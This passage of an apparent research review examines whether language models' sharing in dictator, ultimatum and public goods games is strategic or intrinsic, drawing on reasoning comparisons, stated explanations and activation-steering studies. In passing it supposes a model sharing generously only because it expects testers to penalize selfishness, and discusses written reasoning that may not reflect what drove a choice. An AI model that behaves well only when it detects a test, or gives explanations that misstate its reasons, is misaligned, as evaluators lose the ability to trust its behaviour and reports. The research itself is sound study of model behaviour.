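Reasoning had mixed effects on punishment. In one game, the model gave points to a partner who gave nothing back, and could then give up 6 points to take 30 from that partner. GPT-4o did so in 13 of 100 trials, and the reasoning model o1 did so in 4. In another game, the model saw one player take points from another. GPT-4o punished the taker 98 times and o1 59 times. Gemini's reasoning model also punished less in both games.

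DeepSeek-R1 punished slightly less often than V3 when it was the victim (79 times versus 90) and slightly more often when it was a bystander (100 versus 95). Its minimum acceptable offer in the ultimatum game was 22 points, compared with V3's 10, so it would give up more points to refuse an unequal split. Claude also punished less as a victim and more as a bystander when its reasoning mode was on. Free riding therefore doesn't always come with a reluctance to punish.

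### Ten rounds in mixed groups

To see how reasoning affects a group, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds in groups of four, in every combination from all GPT-4o to all o1. They didn't tell the models how many rounds there would be.

Groups of four GPT-4o players kept contributing at very high rates, while groups of four o1 players contributed about 20 percent of the time. In groups with two of each, the contribution rate began at about 58 percent and ended below 50. GPT-4o cut its contributions after playing with o1, and o1 raised its own, but not by enough to offset the drop.

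Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o. But groups with more o1 players earned less overall, from 3,932 points with none to 740 with four. These totals appear to count only a group's gain over keeping all its points, since four players who always contributed would gain 4,000. Including the points players started with would make the gap much smaller in relative terms.

### Less generous, or more strategic?

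These experiments show that reasoning can make models less generous, but that isn't enough to conclude that their fairness is strategic. If it were, reasoning would reduce sharing when the other player can't retaliate and preserve it when they can. Rand's theory predicts the same pattern in people.

Li and Shirado couldn't test whether reasoning made their paired models' fairness more strategic. Nobody could retaliate in the three cooperation games, and the models played the ultimatum game only as responders. If reasoning had reduced a model's dictator gifts but not its ultimatum offers, its fairness would have become more strategic, whereas an equal drop in both would have meant the model had only become less generous.

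Even ultimatum offers might not have settled the question. On average, the reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek were willing to accept as little as 7, 8 and 22 points, respectively, and each gave more than that as a dictator. If they expected responders to accept the same amounts, the threat of refusal gave them no reason to offer more than they gave as dictators.

The sanctioning game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used doesn't separate the two claims either, because its players chose their own groups.

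### When players can't remember

The closest test is in *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), where seven open models played repeated games against copies of themselves. The models either wrote out their reasoning or gave only their choice. The researchers also varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none, which makes retaliation impossible, to 80.

In the prisoner's dilemma without memory, the models cooperated between about 87 and 100 percent of the time when they answered without reasoning, and 3 to 82 percent of the time when they reasoned first. When players could see one past round, every model cooperated at least 99 percent of the time, with or without reasoning. In these two conditions, reasoning reduced cooperation only where defection would go unpunished. When players could see five rounds, however, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated more than 80 percent of the time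 without reasoning and only 36 percent with it.

Results from the public goods game were less consistent. The table shows the percentage of points contributed. The figures for play without reasoning are approximate because they are calculated from the players' earnings.

| Model | No memory, no reasoning | No memory, reasoning | One round, no reasoning | One round, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
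| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 | 4 | 96 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B | 94 | 66 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 34 | 11 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16 | 4 | 44 | 47 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | 0 | 86 | 73 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The two Llama models fit the strategic pattern almost perfectly. They contributed nearly everything without reasoning, whether or not the players had a memory, but almost nothing with reasoning unless the others could respond. GPT-OSS-120B made the same distinction without writing any reasoning, and Gemma hardly contributed in any condition.

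The instructions may have differed in more than the record of past play. When Gemma could see one past round, it cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, apparently including the first, when there was no history to see. Without memory, it cooperated only 3 percent of the time. The prompts also told players to maximize their long-term rewards, so reasoning may have made a model more strategic by helping it follow that instruction.

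Reasoning could also reduce cooperation that was in the players' own interest. In a trust game with 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100 percent of the time without reasoning and 7 percent with it, and its earnings fell by more than 40 percent. Liu, Li and colleagues suggest that models use their reasoning to list past defections, which makes further retaliation easier to justify. A good strategist would have tried to restore cooperation, so calculated greed does not explain every case in which reasoning reduces it.

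### Does the drop persist in newer models?

In newer models, reasoning is no longer associated with a general drop in cooperation. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared three older non-reasoning models with three newer reasoning models in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. Average cooperation rates were between 43 and 57 percent for the older models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5) and between 52 and 57 percent for the newer ones (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6).

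The newer models cooperated 91 percent of the time with scripted partners who rewarded cooperation and forgave defection, but only 18 percent of the time with partners who exploited them. Most of the apparent shift toward strategy came from Google's models. On the study's 0-to-1 measure of how strongly a partner's behavior influenced a model, Gemini rose from 0.32 to 0.86, while Claude stayed at about 0.95 and GPT fell from 0.72 to 0.69.

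The developers' models differed more clearly in the last round. Against generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. If the partner had a bad reputation, Gemini 3 cooperated more often when the partner's face showed cooperative emotions. The older models had mostly behaved the same in the last round as in earlier rounds. Among OpenAI's models, the reasoning version was therefore more strategic at the end of the game, while Claude still cooperated when its partner could no longer retaliate.

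de Melo and colleagues also included a game in which cooperating was always the best choice for the player. The older models cooperated in only about 60 percent of rounds, and the newer ones did so every time. Reasoning models therefore aren't simply inclined to defect. They can also recognize when cooperation pays, which some of their predecessors missed.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the newer models had different training. They also had to explain every decision, whereas the older models did so only in separate runs. Even with reduced thinking budgets, the newer models did better than the older ones in the game where cooperation was always profitable, so some of the improvement must come from something other than longer thinking.

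In Affonso's study of 25 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 percent of the time in its standard mode and 26.5 percent in its thinking mode. The cooperation rates of the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 were within a percentage point of each other.

These small differences don't rule out an effect of reasoning. The standard models also wrote some text while deciding, so they may have reasoned as well. Most of the games also lasted ten rounds, so players could usually retaliate, and Rand's theory predicts that deliberation matters least when they can. The last round is more informative because players can't retaliate after it. DeepSeek-R1's cooperation stayed flat to the end, while cooperation by the thinking version of Haiku held steady until round 9 and then declined.

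### What the reasoning is aimed at

Reasoning may mainly help a model pursue whatever it takes to be the task's goal. In *Sparks of Rationality*, models with thinking enabled defaulted to maximizing expected gains when the task gave them no other goal. Li and Shirado's prompts mentioned only points, and GPT-4o seems to have treated maximizing its points as the goal.

Reasoning can have the opposite effect, making models more considerate, when their instructions include a moral reminder. *HarvestBench* (2026), which isn't an economic game, tests whether AI agents will accept a cost to avoid driving over animals. With the reminder, Claude Haiku 4.5 drove over 4.5 percent of the animals when it reasoned and 94.3 percent when it didn't. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 5.4 and 60.9 percent. Without the reminder, the models drove over most of the animals whether or not they reasoned.

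Training can also change whether reasoning leads a model to cooperate. Liu, Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-run benefits in public goods games. With 80 rounds of memory, its contributions rose from 50 to nearly 100 percent, and its cooperation in the trust game rose from 35 to 100 percent, although the training included no trust games. But 98 percent of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to think further ahead.

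Li and Shirado suggest that human feedback teaches models to give spontaneously, while reasoning techniques inherit a competitive approach from systems built to win games such as poker. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. It also fits poorly with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the internal features related to fairness in Llama-3.1-8B were mostly ones that are active in deliberative tasks.

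The contrast between Claude and GPT suggests that developers' training matters. Affonso also found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its reasoning ability did. But no developer has published a comparison of the same model trained to reason in different ways, so the cause of the difference remains uncertain.

Some evidence also suggests that models use reasoning to consider consequences. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) told models that their actions would be public. For GLM 5.3, a reasoning model, most of the resulting change in behavior came in responses whose reasoning mentioned a relevant motive, such as reputation.

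The missing experiment would have one model play the dictator and ultimatum games with its reasoning on and off, to test whether the gap between its offers in the two games changes. It would need many versions of the instructions, because wording affects the results. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, ran both games with and without written reasoning and found that a model's behavior under one wording often failed to predict its behavior under another. Reasoning made behavior more consistent on average, but not in every case. They studied consistency rather than fairness, but data of this kind could show whether reasoning widens the gap.

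## Do stated reasons and internal workings show why models share?

The explanations models generate for generous ultimatum offers often mention the risk of refusal, which is a strategic reason to share. These explanations may not describe what produced the offers, and some offers left the proposer so little that a refusal would have cost it almost nothing. Researchers have also changed how much models give by altering the models' internal activity, but no one has yet shown that a model's offers depend on an internal representation of the other player's power to retaliate.

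### Six models explain their offers

In a January 2026 working paper, Araujo and Uhlig had six models propose how to divide $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 in the ultimatum game. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the responder was either a person or another AI. Each proposal prompt asked how much to propose and why. Separate prompts asked for the smallest share a responder should accept. The answers varied so little that the researchers cut the repetitions of each combination from 100 to 50.

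| Model | Mean offer (%) | Mean minimum acceptable offer (%) | Change in offer per tenfold rise in the sum (points) | Change in minimum per tenfold rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 | +5.7 | −5.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1 | 16.5 | −5.1 | −6.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 | −9.3 | +2.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 | −5.5 | +0.4 |
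| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 | −13.2 | −4.9 |

On average, every model offered 7 to 34 points more than the minimum it set as a responder. If each model's offers were based on its own minimum as a guide to what responders would accept, the two should also have moved together as the sum grew. The DeepSeek model and the smaller Llama lowered both, and GPT-5 mini changed neither. Gemma raised its offers while lowering its minimum, and the larger Llama did the opposite. This is only a rough check, because the averages combine different pairings of people and AIs.

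Four of the models offered more to people than to AIs, which would make sense if they expected people to refuse more readily. The difference was largest for the DeepSeek model, at 27 points. Gemma offered people 24 points less than AIs.

When models gave away more than half, they usually described refusal as the main danger and recommended conceding more to avoid it. They mostly presented fairness as a way to get the offer accepted. Many models also stopped splitting equally when the sum or the opponent changed, but kept writing about fairness. In one case, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 out of $10 and give $9 to an AI, to maximize the chance of getting anything. GPT-5 mini instead justified offering 1 percent by arguing that a rational responder would accept any positive amount.

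Some explanations misused game theory, for instance by recommending tit-for-tat in a game with only one round. Araujo and Uhlig also consider it a mistake to claim that a very generous split is a Nash equilibrium, though it can be one if the responder commits to refusing anything less.

Araujo and Uhlig changed their summary of these results between versions. The January abstract describes an "altruistic" mode and lists as its third finding that proposers gave up a large share of the money they could have earned. The first abstract from the National Bureau of Economic Research, published under the same title, kept that wording. In the revised abstract, Araujo and Uhlig replaced the third finding with the statement that the altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk", which presents the offers as strategic rather than kind.

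### Do the offers make sense as strategy?

A proposer who offers 68 of 100 tokens can earn at most 32. An even split earns more on average unless responders refuse it more than 36 percent of the time. An offer of 90 can earn more than an even split only if responders refuse the even split more than 80 percent of the time. People almost always accept half, and Mistral's own average minimum as a responder was slightly below half. Bellemare and colleagues found that many people would refuse very high offers, so extreme generosity might make a refusal more likely.

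The clearest case is Llama 3.3 70B, which offered almost everything when it played for itself against another AI. Fear of refusal can't justify offering everything, because the proposer then earns nothing whether or not the responder accepts.

Intrinsic fairness doesn't explain giving more than half either, since a player who only dislikes inequality would stop at half. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training from human feedback made the models too polite, but they didn't compare any model before and after such training, so this remains a guess. The answer format may also have contributed. The prompt said the proposer had a sum "to distribute", and the model had to fill in one amount to "keep" and another to "distribute". A model that entered the whole sum under "distribute" may have misread the label.

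The January paper's estimates of forgone earnings are less helpful than they appear. Araujo and Uhlig assumed that people accept any offer of at least 25 percent and that an AI responder has the same minimum the model set as responder in that situation. They compared the proposer's earnings with the most it could have earned under these assumptions. If an offer is below the assumed minimum, they treat it as refused and the proposer earns nothing.

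This measure therefore treats stinginess and extreme generosity alike. When advising a person who faced an AI, the DeepSeek model recommended offering about 10 percent. When it played the AI responder in the same situation, its minimum acceptable offer was higher than that at every sum. By the paper's measure, its advice lost 100 percent of the possible earnings because it was too selfish. The result also suggests that the model didn't base its recommendation on what it would accept itself.

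Many of the models' explanations were strategic, but their offers often weren't good strategies. A model might have aimed to avoid having its offer refused and calculated badly, or it might have chosen a generous amount for another reason and then given a plausible explanation. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities without a dictator game for comparison.

### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

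Araujo and Uhlig warn that a model's explanation isn't reliable evidence that the model chose its offer through careful optimization. Their answer template put the explanation before the amount, so the explanation could have influenced the choice. But a model may also favor an amount before it starts writing and then produce reasons that fit.

Researchers call a written explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. One common test adds a hint to a question and checks whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that relied on hints acknowledged doing so less than 20 percent of the time. Still, *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison found reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, although it used only one kind of hint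 and one set of exam questions.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. On other tasks, a model may keep writing reasons long after it has settled on an answer. An even split takes no calculation, so a model's explanation for choosing one deserves less trust than the steps of a hard proof.

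Experimenters can change a model's written reasoning to test whether it affects the model's decision. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four such tests from earlier work: removing the reasoning, inserting mistakes, rephrasing it, and replacing it with meaningless text. In an ultimatum game, the experimenter could insert the sentence "this responder accepts any offer" into the model's reasoning. If the offer didn't change, the model's written reasoning about refusal probably wasn't influencing the offer.

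*Position* (2026), which argues that developers should train models to be more consistent with themselves, describes another approach, in which the experimenter changes the factor the model called decisive and checks whether its behavior changes accordingly. If a model says it offers half to avoid refusal, the experimenter removes the other player's power to refuse, which turns the game into a dictator game. The offer gap between the two games therefore also tests the model's explanation. Adding penalties would similarly test the explanation given by o1-mini, which justified its free riding by the lack of them.

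### Finding features linked to giving

Researchers can examine a model's internal workings instead of relying on what it writes. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and its internal state after each layer is a long list of numbers called activations. Many signals overlap in this list, and a separate network called a sparse autoencoder can separate them into a small number of active features, each with its own direction in the space of activations. Many features correspond to a recognizable idea.

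Zhang and colleagues used this method to study giving in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

1. They gave the model two versions of the dictator game that differed by one word, which described the player as either "generous" or "selfish". The generous player gave 49.1 percent and the selfish one 22.1 percent.
2. At each of the model's 32 layers, they subtracted the internal state for the selfish prompt from the state for the generous one. They then calculated *A* = **δ** · **d** for each feature, where **δ** is this difference and **d** is the feature's direction. A large score means that the feature accounts for much of the difference.
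3. They repeated the comparison with eight more pairs of prompts, which varied the sum or the wording. They kept only features that ranked among the top 1,000 in their layer for every pair and always pointed the same way. From these, they selected the 2,048 with the highest average scores, about 0.024 percent of all the model's features.
4. They checked when the features were active on other tasks. They labeled 328 of them "System 2" because they were relatively more active on problems that require several steps of reasoning, and 327 "System 1" because they were more active on quick judgments, such as whether a film review is positive.
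5. They replaced the values of selected features under one prompt with the values from the other, without changing the text the model read.

The last step, called activation patching, tests whether the features affect the gift or merely accompany it. Giving the System 2 features their "selfish" values reduced the generous player's gift by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same to the System 1 features reduced it by 1.0 point, and to a random set of unlabeled features by 0.6. The opposite replacement made the selfish player more generous.

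Zhang and colleagues then combined the System 1 and System 2 features into a steering vector **f**, which they added to the model's internal state **h** at each layer:

**h′** = **h** + α**f**

A positive α pushes the model toward the state it was in when told to be generous, and a negative α pushes it toward the state it was in when told to be selfish. With a neutral prompt that used neither word, a positive α moved gifts toward half and a negative α moved them toward zero.

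This is good evidence that the features can control giving, but weaker evidence that they explain why the model normally gives so much. With the neutral prompt and no steering, the model gave 46.4 percent, almost as much as when told to be generous. Most of the difference between the two original prompts therefore came from the word "selfish", so the features may mainly reflect how the model follows an instruction to be selfish.

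Zhang and colleagues labeled each feature by the words it made the model more likely to produce. "Split" and "equal" counted as fairness, but so did "50", which is also an answer to the question. A feature could therefore be labeled as fairness just because it made a particular number more likely. They had no category for strategic fear of retaliation, and they counted "reject" and "refuse" as negative sentiment.

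### Does the effect carry over to other games?

The steering vector came entirely from dictator games, but it also changed choices in games where the other player could respond. Positive steering raised ultimatum offers and public-good contributions, and negative steering lowered both. In the trust game, where the other player can return some of the money, the model sent 16.4 percent without steering, 43.2 percent with positive steering and 2.8 percent with negative steering.

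If the model's ultimatum offers were purely strategic, making it more selfish shouldn't have lowered them much, because the other player could still refuse. The offers did drop, which suggests that the model was making them partly out of generosity and not only to avoid refusal.

But steering may also have changed what the model expected from responders. Negative steering lowered the minimum offer the model would accept as a responder. If the model expected other responders to accept less too, it could have offered less for purely strategic reasons.

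The change in minimum offers is also odd under Fehr and Schmidt's theory, in which people give because they dislike having more than others and refuse offers because they dislike having less. A kinder responder therefore has no obvious reason to demand more. Positive steering may have strengthened a general preference for equal outcomes or just favored larger numbers.

Another serious possibility is that steering makes the model favor larger numbers in general, rather than generosity. In every prompt used to find the features, the model stated how much the other player would receive, so a more generous answer was also a larger number. The same was true of offers, contributions and investments in the other games. Zhang and colleagues tested for this with three short arithmetic puzzles, and steering hardly changed the answers. But a puzzle with one correct answer leaves less room for a shift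 than a free choice between 0 and 100. Asking the model how much it would keep would be a better control, because the generous answer would then be the smaller number.

### Steering generosity in other experiments

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found a similar effect in Qwen 2.5-7B with a vector derived from moral dilemmas instead of economic games. They recorded the model's internal state as it gave altruistic and selfish answers to 50 dilemmas, such as whether to volunteer time or help a coworker. The vector was the average difference between the two sets of recordings. Adding it to the model's internal state raised the model's dictator gift from 15 to as much as 55 dollars out of 100, and also raised its ultimatum offers. Because the vector came from written answers about everyday life, a preference for larger numbers is a less likely explanation here.

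Steering also changed the reasons the model gave. It wrote more about "utility" and the absence of future consequences when steered toward selfishness, and more about kindness when steered toward altruism. A single internal change can therefore alter both a choice and its justification, so the two can match even if the written reason did not cause the choice.

Steering can also change what a model says and how much it gives by different amounts, or in opposite directions. When the model had to compensate someone for a past loss, strong steering toward altruism tripled its altruism rating from an AI judge but raised the payment by only half. In another experiment, steering toward forgiveness made the model sound more forgiving in a trust game but entrust less money to the other player. Strong steering away from altruism sometimes increased gifts, so selfishness may not be the exact opposite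 of altruism inside the model.

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Modig and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the models it tested preferred equal splits in dictator-style games. Estimates based on Fehr and Schmidt's formula put the models' dislike of inequality above what experiments typically find in people. Internal steering reliably moved the models toward maximizing their own payoff, while prompts that assigned them personas had less effect.

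Steering a model's internal workings doesn't always have such predictable effects. Ma (2025), in *Computational Basis of LLM's Decision Making in Social Simulation*, tried to change how a player's gender affected giving in the dictator game in Llama-3.1-8B. Of 1,891 combinations of layer and steering strength, 320 produced a statistically significant gender effect. In nearly all of these, female players were more likely to give, even when the steering should have had the opposite effect. Steering strength had almost no relation to the result.

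An internal mechanism for cooperation may also respond to words instead of incentives. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found a direction in Llama-3-8B's internal activity that controlled its choice in the prisoner's dilemma. Setting the activity along this direction to different values varied the probability of cooperation from 0 to 92.5 percent. The pattern was already present before instruction tuning, so human feedback didn't create it.

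However, the pattern appeared only when the prompt called the options "Cooperate" and "Defect". Three larger models cooperated at least 89 percent of the time under those names, even when the payoffs and the description of the game changed. When the options became "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to between 36 and 52 percent, so much of the apparent willingness to cooperate was a response to the word "Cooperate".

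Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's account of why models differ is less well supported. They report that the strength of the pull toward cooperation in the final layer matches how three models play after reasoning. But Llama-3-70B had the strongest pull, and the paper's results show that it defected almost every time after reasoning.

### What an internal test of strategic fairness would need

All these experiments changed how generous or cooperative a model was. To test whether its fairness is strategic, researchers would need to change only whether the model represents the other player as able to retaliate.

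They could start with two ultimatum prompts that differ only in what a refusal does. In one, both players get nothing. In the other, only the responder loses. Comparing the model's internal states might reveal a direction **v**, scaled to length 1, that represents the threat to the proposer. The researchers would then give the model the first prompt but set its activity along **v** to *c*, the average level under the second:

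**h′** = **h** + (*c* − **h** · **v**)**v**

The model would still read that it loses everything if its offer is refused, but its internal state would resemble that of a proposer who loses nothing from a refusal. The reverse change would make a harmless refusal look costly.

| Internal change | If fairness is strategic | If fairness is intrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the threat from an ultimatum game | Offer falls toward the dictator gift | Offer stays about the same |
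| Add the threat to a game with harmless refusals | Offer rises | Offer stays about the same |

The researchers would also have to show that **v** represents the threat. After the change, the model should give a different answer when asked how much a refusal would cost it. **v** should also affect contributions when other players can impose fines, while random directions of the same size should have little effect. Half the prompts should ask how much the model keeps, so that **v** can't just encode larger offers.

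Ma has already run parts of this test. Models playing the dictator had 2.26 times the odds of giving something when they would meet the recipient afterward, and Ma identified an internal direction for this difference. A future meeting gives the recipient a chance to retaliate, but it could also make the dictator feel closer to them. Ma steered only the direction for gender, so the experiment doesn't show whether suppressing the direction for a future meeting would have reduced giving.

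Sun and Zhang found that the direction for a model's own altruism was partly separate from the direction for how altruistic it expected others to be. Researchers may therefore be able to change a model's beliefs without changing its preferences, as the test requires. But Sun and Zhang steered expectations of kindness, not refusal, and measured the model's predictions about others rather than its own offers. Models may also represent retaliation. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports that concepts related to punishment appeared more often in reasoning about some opponents than about others.

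If steering did not change the offer, the result would be hard to interpret. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), steering models' beliefs about an opponent, for example toward the opponent holding a stronger card in a simple poker game, changed their actions consistently but only slightly. In *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of how models reason about cultural norms, internal features predicted responses much better than they controlled them. An unchanged offer could therefore mean that the model is intrinsically fair, that it represents the threat but makes little use of it, or that the researchers steered the model along the wrong internal direction.

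The test also needs a model that responds to threats and has publicly available weights. Llama-3.1-8B is a poor choice because it is already too generous to powerless recipients. Of the five models with a positive offer gap in the experiment by Polachek and colleagues, only DeepSeek-R1 has public weights, and its gap was small. Llama-3.3-70B may be a better candidate, because in the public goods game that Liu and colleagues used to study memory, its contributions after reasoning depended on whether the other players could respond.

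## Could recall, wording or awareness of a test explain the results?

Recall, wording and awareness of a test probably each explain some of the results. Wording has the clearest effect. DeepSeek-R1 gave powerless recipients nothing under one set of instructions and more than a quarter of the sum under another. Recall of published experiments explains less, because many models do things that people in those experiments rarely did. Awareness of being tested is the hardest to rule out, because a purely strategic model that expected its testers to penalize selfishness might share generously in every game.

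### Recall of published experiments

People have written about the ultimatum and dictator games for decades, so a model's training data probably include both the theory and the typical results many times over. A model could therefore give the usual answer without reasoning about the game. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) describes the same problem in psychology, where the training data contain detailed accounts of classic experiments and their results.

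A proposer that remembers how often people refuse low offers, and sets its offer accordingly, is still being strategic. But a model that simply repeats the typical offer and the typical gift would show the same offer gap as humans, even though the threat of refusal had no influence on its choices.

Polachek and colleagues published two examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about how to divide 20 rupees in the ultimatum game, and both draw on past research. In the first, R1 wrote "I remember from studies that people don't always act purely rationally". It added that people often refuse less than 20 percent, so it chose 5 rupees as a safe offer. In the second, it went back and forth between 1, 5, 8 and 10 rupees and cited the averages from real experiments in favor of the higher numbers. It again chose 5. Neither example is typical, because R1's average offer for this sum was about 6 percent,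 or little more than 1 rupee.

Araujo and Uhlig call the copying of published results "Parrot Mode" and conclude from the models' explanations that it played little or no role. The explanations are weak evidence, for reasons that Araujo and Uhlig themselves give. The offers are better evidence, because two of their models gave away more than 60 percent on average, which matches neither the theory nor the human results. Polachek and colleagues found large negative gaps, such as GPT-4's, which are also the opposite of the textbook finding.

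Recall is a more plausible explanation for the models whose results look most human. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had average gaps of 11 and 15 points, close to the 12 points that the human meta-analyses imply. A model that copied the human averages would show a similar gap. But it should show that gap at every sum, whereas GPT-5.1's gap ranged from 1 to 30 points.

### Disguised and altered games

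Researchers can test for recall by changing the payoffs so that the textbook answer becomes wrong. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* let responders earn points by refusing, and eleven of the twelve models failed to adjust correctly. These failures could come from repeating a remembered answer or from misreading the rules.

Another way is to keep the payoffs but hide which game is being played. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a design from an experiment on people, in which players choose between yellow and blue and see nothing that suggests game theory. Its stated reason is that models know far more economic theory than the average person, which makes them poor stand-ins for ordinary players. Labels clearly matter, since the models Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested cooperated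 far less when "Cooperate" and "Defect" became "Circle" and "Square".

Renaming the options doesn't show whether the models were recalling experiments. "Cooperate" is a word of praise as well as a technical term, so a model might choose it without recognizing the prisoner's dilemma. A model may also identify the game from its payoffs even when the options have been renamed.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* goes further by comparing the textbook version of each psychology experiment with an invented version that has the same structure but overlaps as little as possible with likely training data. One effect appeared only with the familiar label, and another appeared with or without it. A third needed the label but was stronger when the label was paired with invented content. A fourth never appeared, and the fifth depended on whether the model was willing to do the task. Because the results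 varied so much, a finding about recall in one experiment can't be assumed to hold for another, and the ultimatum and dictator games need their own tests.

Dong and colleagues have built much of what such a test requires. They wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven games, including the dictator, ultimatum and public goods games, changing the story but not the decision. A model that responds to the other player's power should still offer more when that player can refuse, whatever the story, while one that had only memorized the famous version should behave differently when the story is unfamiliar.

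Li and Shirado didn't tell models in advance that their public goods game would repeat, because the models' training data may include the claim that cooperation is beneficial in repeated games. They wrote in the prompt only that future interaction was uncertain.

### Why did DeepSeek-R1 give nothing in one study and 28 percent in another?

In both experiments, R1 divided a sum with someone who couldn't refuse. Polachek and colleagues ran 1,500 such games, and R1 gave nothing in nearly all of them. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, it gave 27.6 percent on average over 100 games, with little variation. The difference is too large and consistent to be due to chance, but the prompts had little in common.

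| Part of the prompt | Polachek and colleagues | Li and Shirado |
|---|---|---|
| Sum to divide | 20 to 200,000 rupees | 100 points |
| Role | "Proposer", answering as if human | Participant in a study |
| Starting position | The model already has 0 or 493 rupees | The partner starts with 0 points |
| Advice | Offer the minimum to leave with the most money | None; the best strategy is "uncertain" |
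| Later meetings | Not mentioned | "Uncertain" |
| Mean gift | About 0% | 27.6% |

The advice in the Indian instructions is the most likely reason R1 gave nothing as dictator. The instructions state twice that the proposer keeps the most money by giving the recipient as little as possible. In the second published example of its reasoning, R1 repeatedly returned to this advice but did not follow it because the recipient might refuse. A dictator's recipient cannot refuse, so a concern for fairness was the only remaining reason to give more.

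The prospect of meeting the partner again probably doesn't explain why R1 gave more in Li and Shirado's version either. That version included a sentence about an uncertain future, so R1 could have given to avoid later retaliation, and the game wouldn't then be a pure dictator game. But their prisoner's dilemma and public goods game contained the same sentence, and R1 didn't cooperate once in 200 trials. If the prospect of meeting again had led R1 to give, it should have led R1 to cooperate in those games too.

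The advice had much less effect on GPT-4o, which gave 49.6 percent in Li and Shirado's experiment and 46.2 percent in Polachek and colleagues', a drop of about 3 points compared with R1's 28. Without the advice, both models shared with powerless recipients and would have passed as intrinsically fair to some degree, but only GPT-4o kept sharing after reading that it would earn more by not sharing.

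This suggests measuring how easily a model becomes less fair, as well as how much it gives. The currency, the human role and the starting positions may all have contributed to R1's result. So to confirm that the advice was responsible, an experimenter could run the Indian dictator game with and without those two sentences and change nothing else.

### System prompts and personas

Chatbots usually receive a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the developer places before the user's message. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested whether this prompt changes how much models give in the dictator game. Eight models, mostly small or older ones, played the game with eight system prompts. One was empty, three were very short, and four were long prompts from real products (DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini). The researchers used ten neutral wordings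 of the game and repeated each ten times, so that the results wouldn't depend on a single odd phrase.

Most models usually split the money evenly whatever the system prompt, amount or unit, so no single prompt explains the even splits. When models departed from an even split, they usually gave more than half. Only Qwen tended to keep more for itself.

The short system prompts made little difference, except to Mixtral. DeepSeek's and Grok's long prompts each made several models more generous, while Claude's had no significant effect. The paper lists DeepSeek and Llama among the models that became more generous, but elsewhere describes both as stable.

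Some models also reacted to details that shouldn't matter. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it said "Bitcoin". It also became more generous as the amount rose, whereas people become less generous. Each model converted its own written replies into an amount kept and an amount given, which is a weakness in the design because a model that confused the two would look generous by mistake.

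Adding "respond as if you are human" to a prompt, as Polachek and colleagues did, doesn't guarantee a fair comparison with human players. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma (2024) varied the personas and the framing of the dictator game and found that a human-like identity didn't produce human-like behavior. How closely the models matched people depended on the model and the prompt, without a clear pattern.

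*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was also sensitive to the format of the persona, the framing of the instructions and the way the prompt presented earlier rounds. The paper reports significant differences between framings in models from more than one family.

However, prompts do not determine everything, because a model told to be greedy can be less greedy than the instruction implies. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) had six models bargain over 10 dollars as greedy, fair or selfless players in 2,700 simulated games. The researchers expected a greedy proposer to keep at least 70 percent and a selfless one at most 30 percent. The models almost always chose a strategy that suited their persona,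 such as "proposing greedily", but the greedy and selfless players' results fell short of these ranges.

Yadav and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences makes models less likely to behave in extreme ways. That would fit the even splits in Einwiller and colleagues' experiment, but the evidence is indirect. The expected ranges were rules of thumb. A refusal usually led to another round of bargaining, up to a limit of five, so it did less harm to the proposer's outcome than in the standard game.

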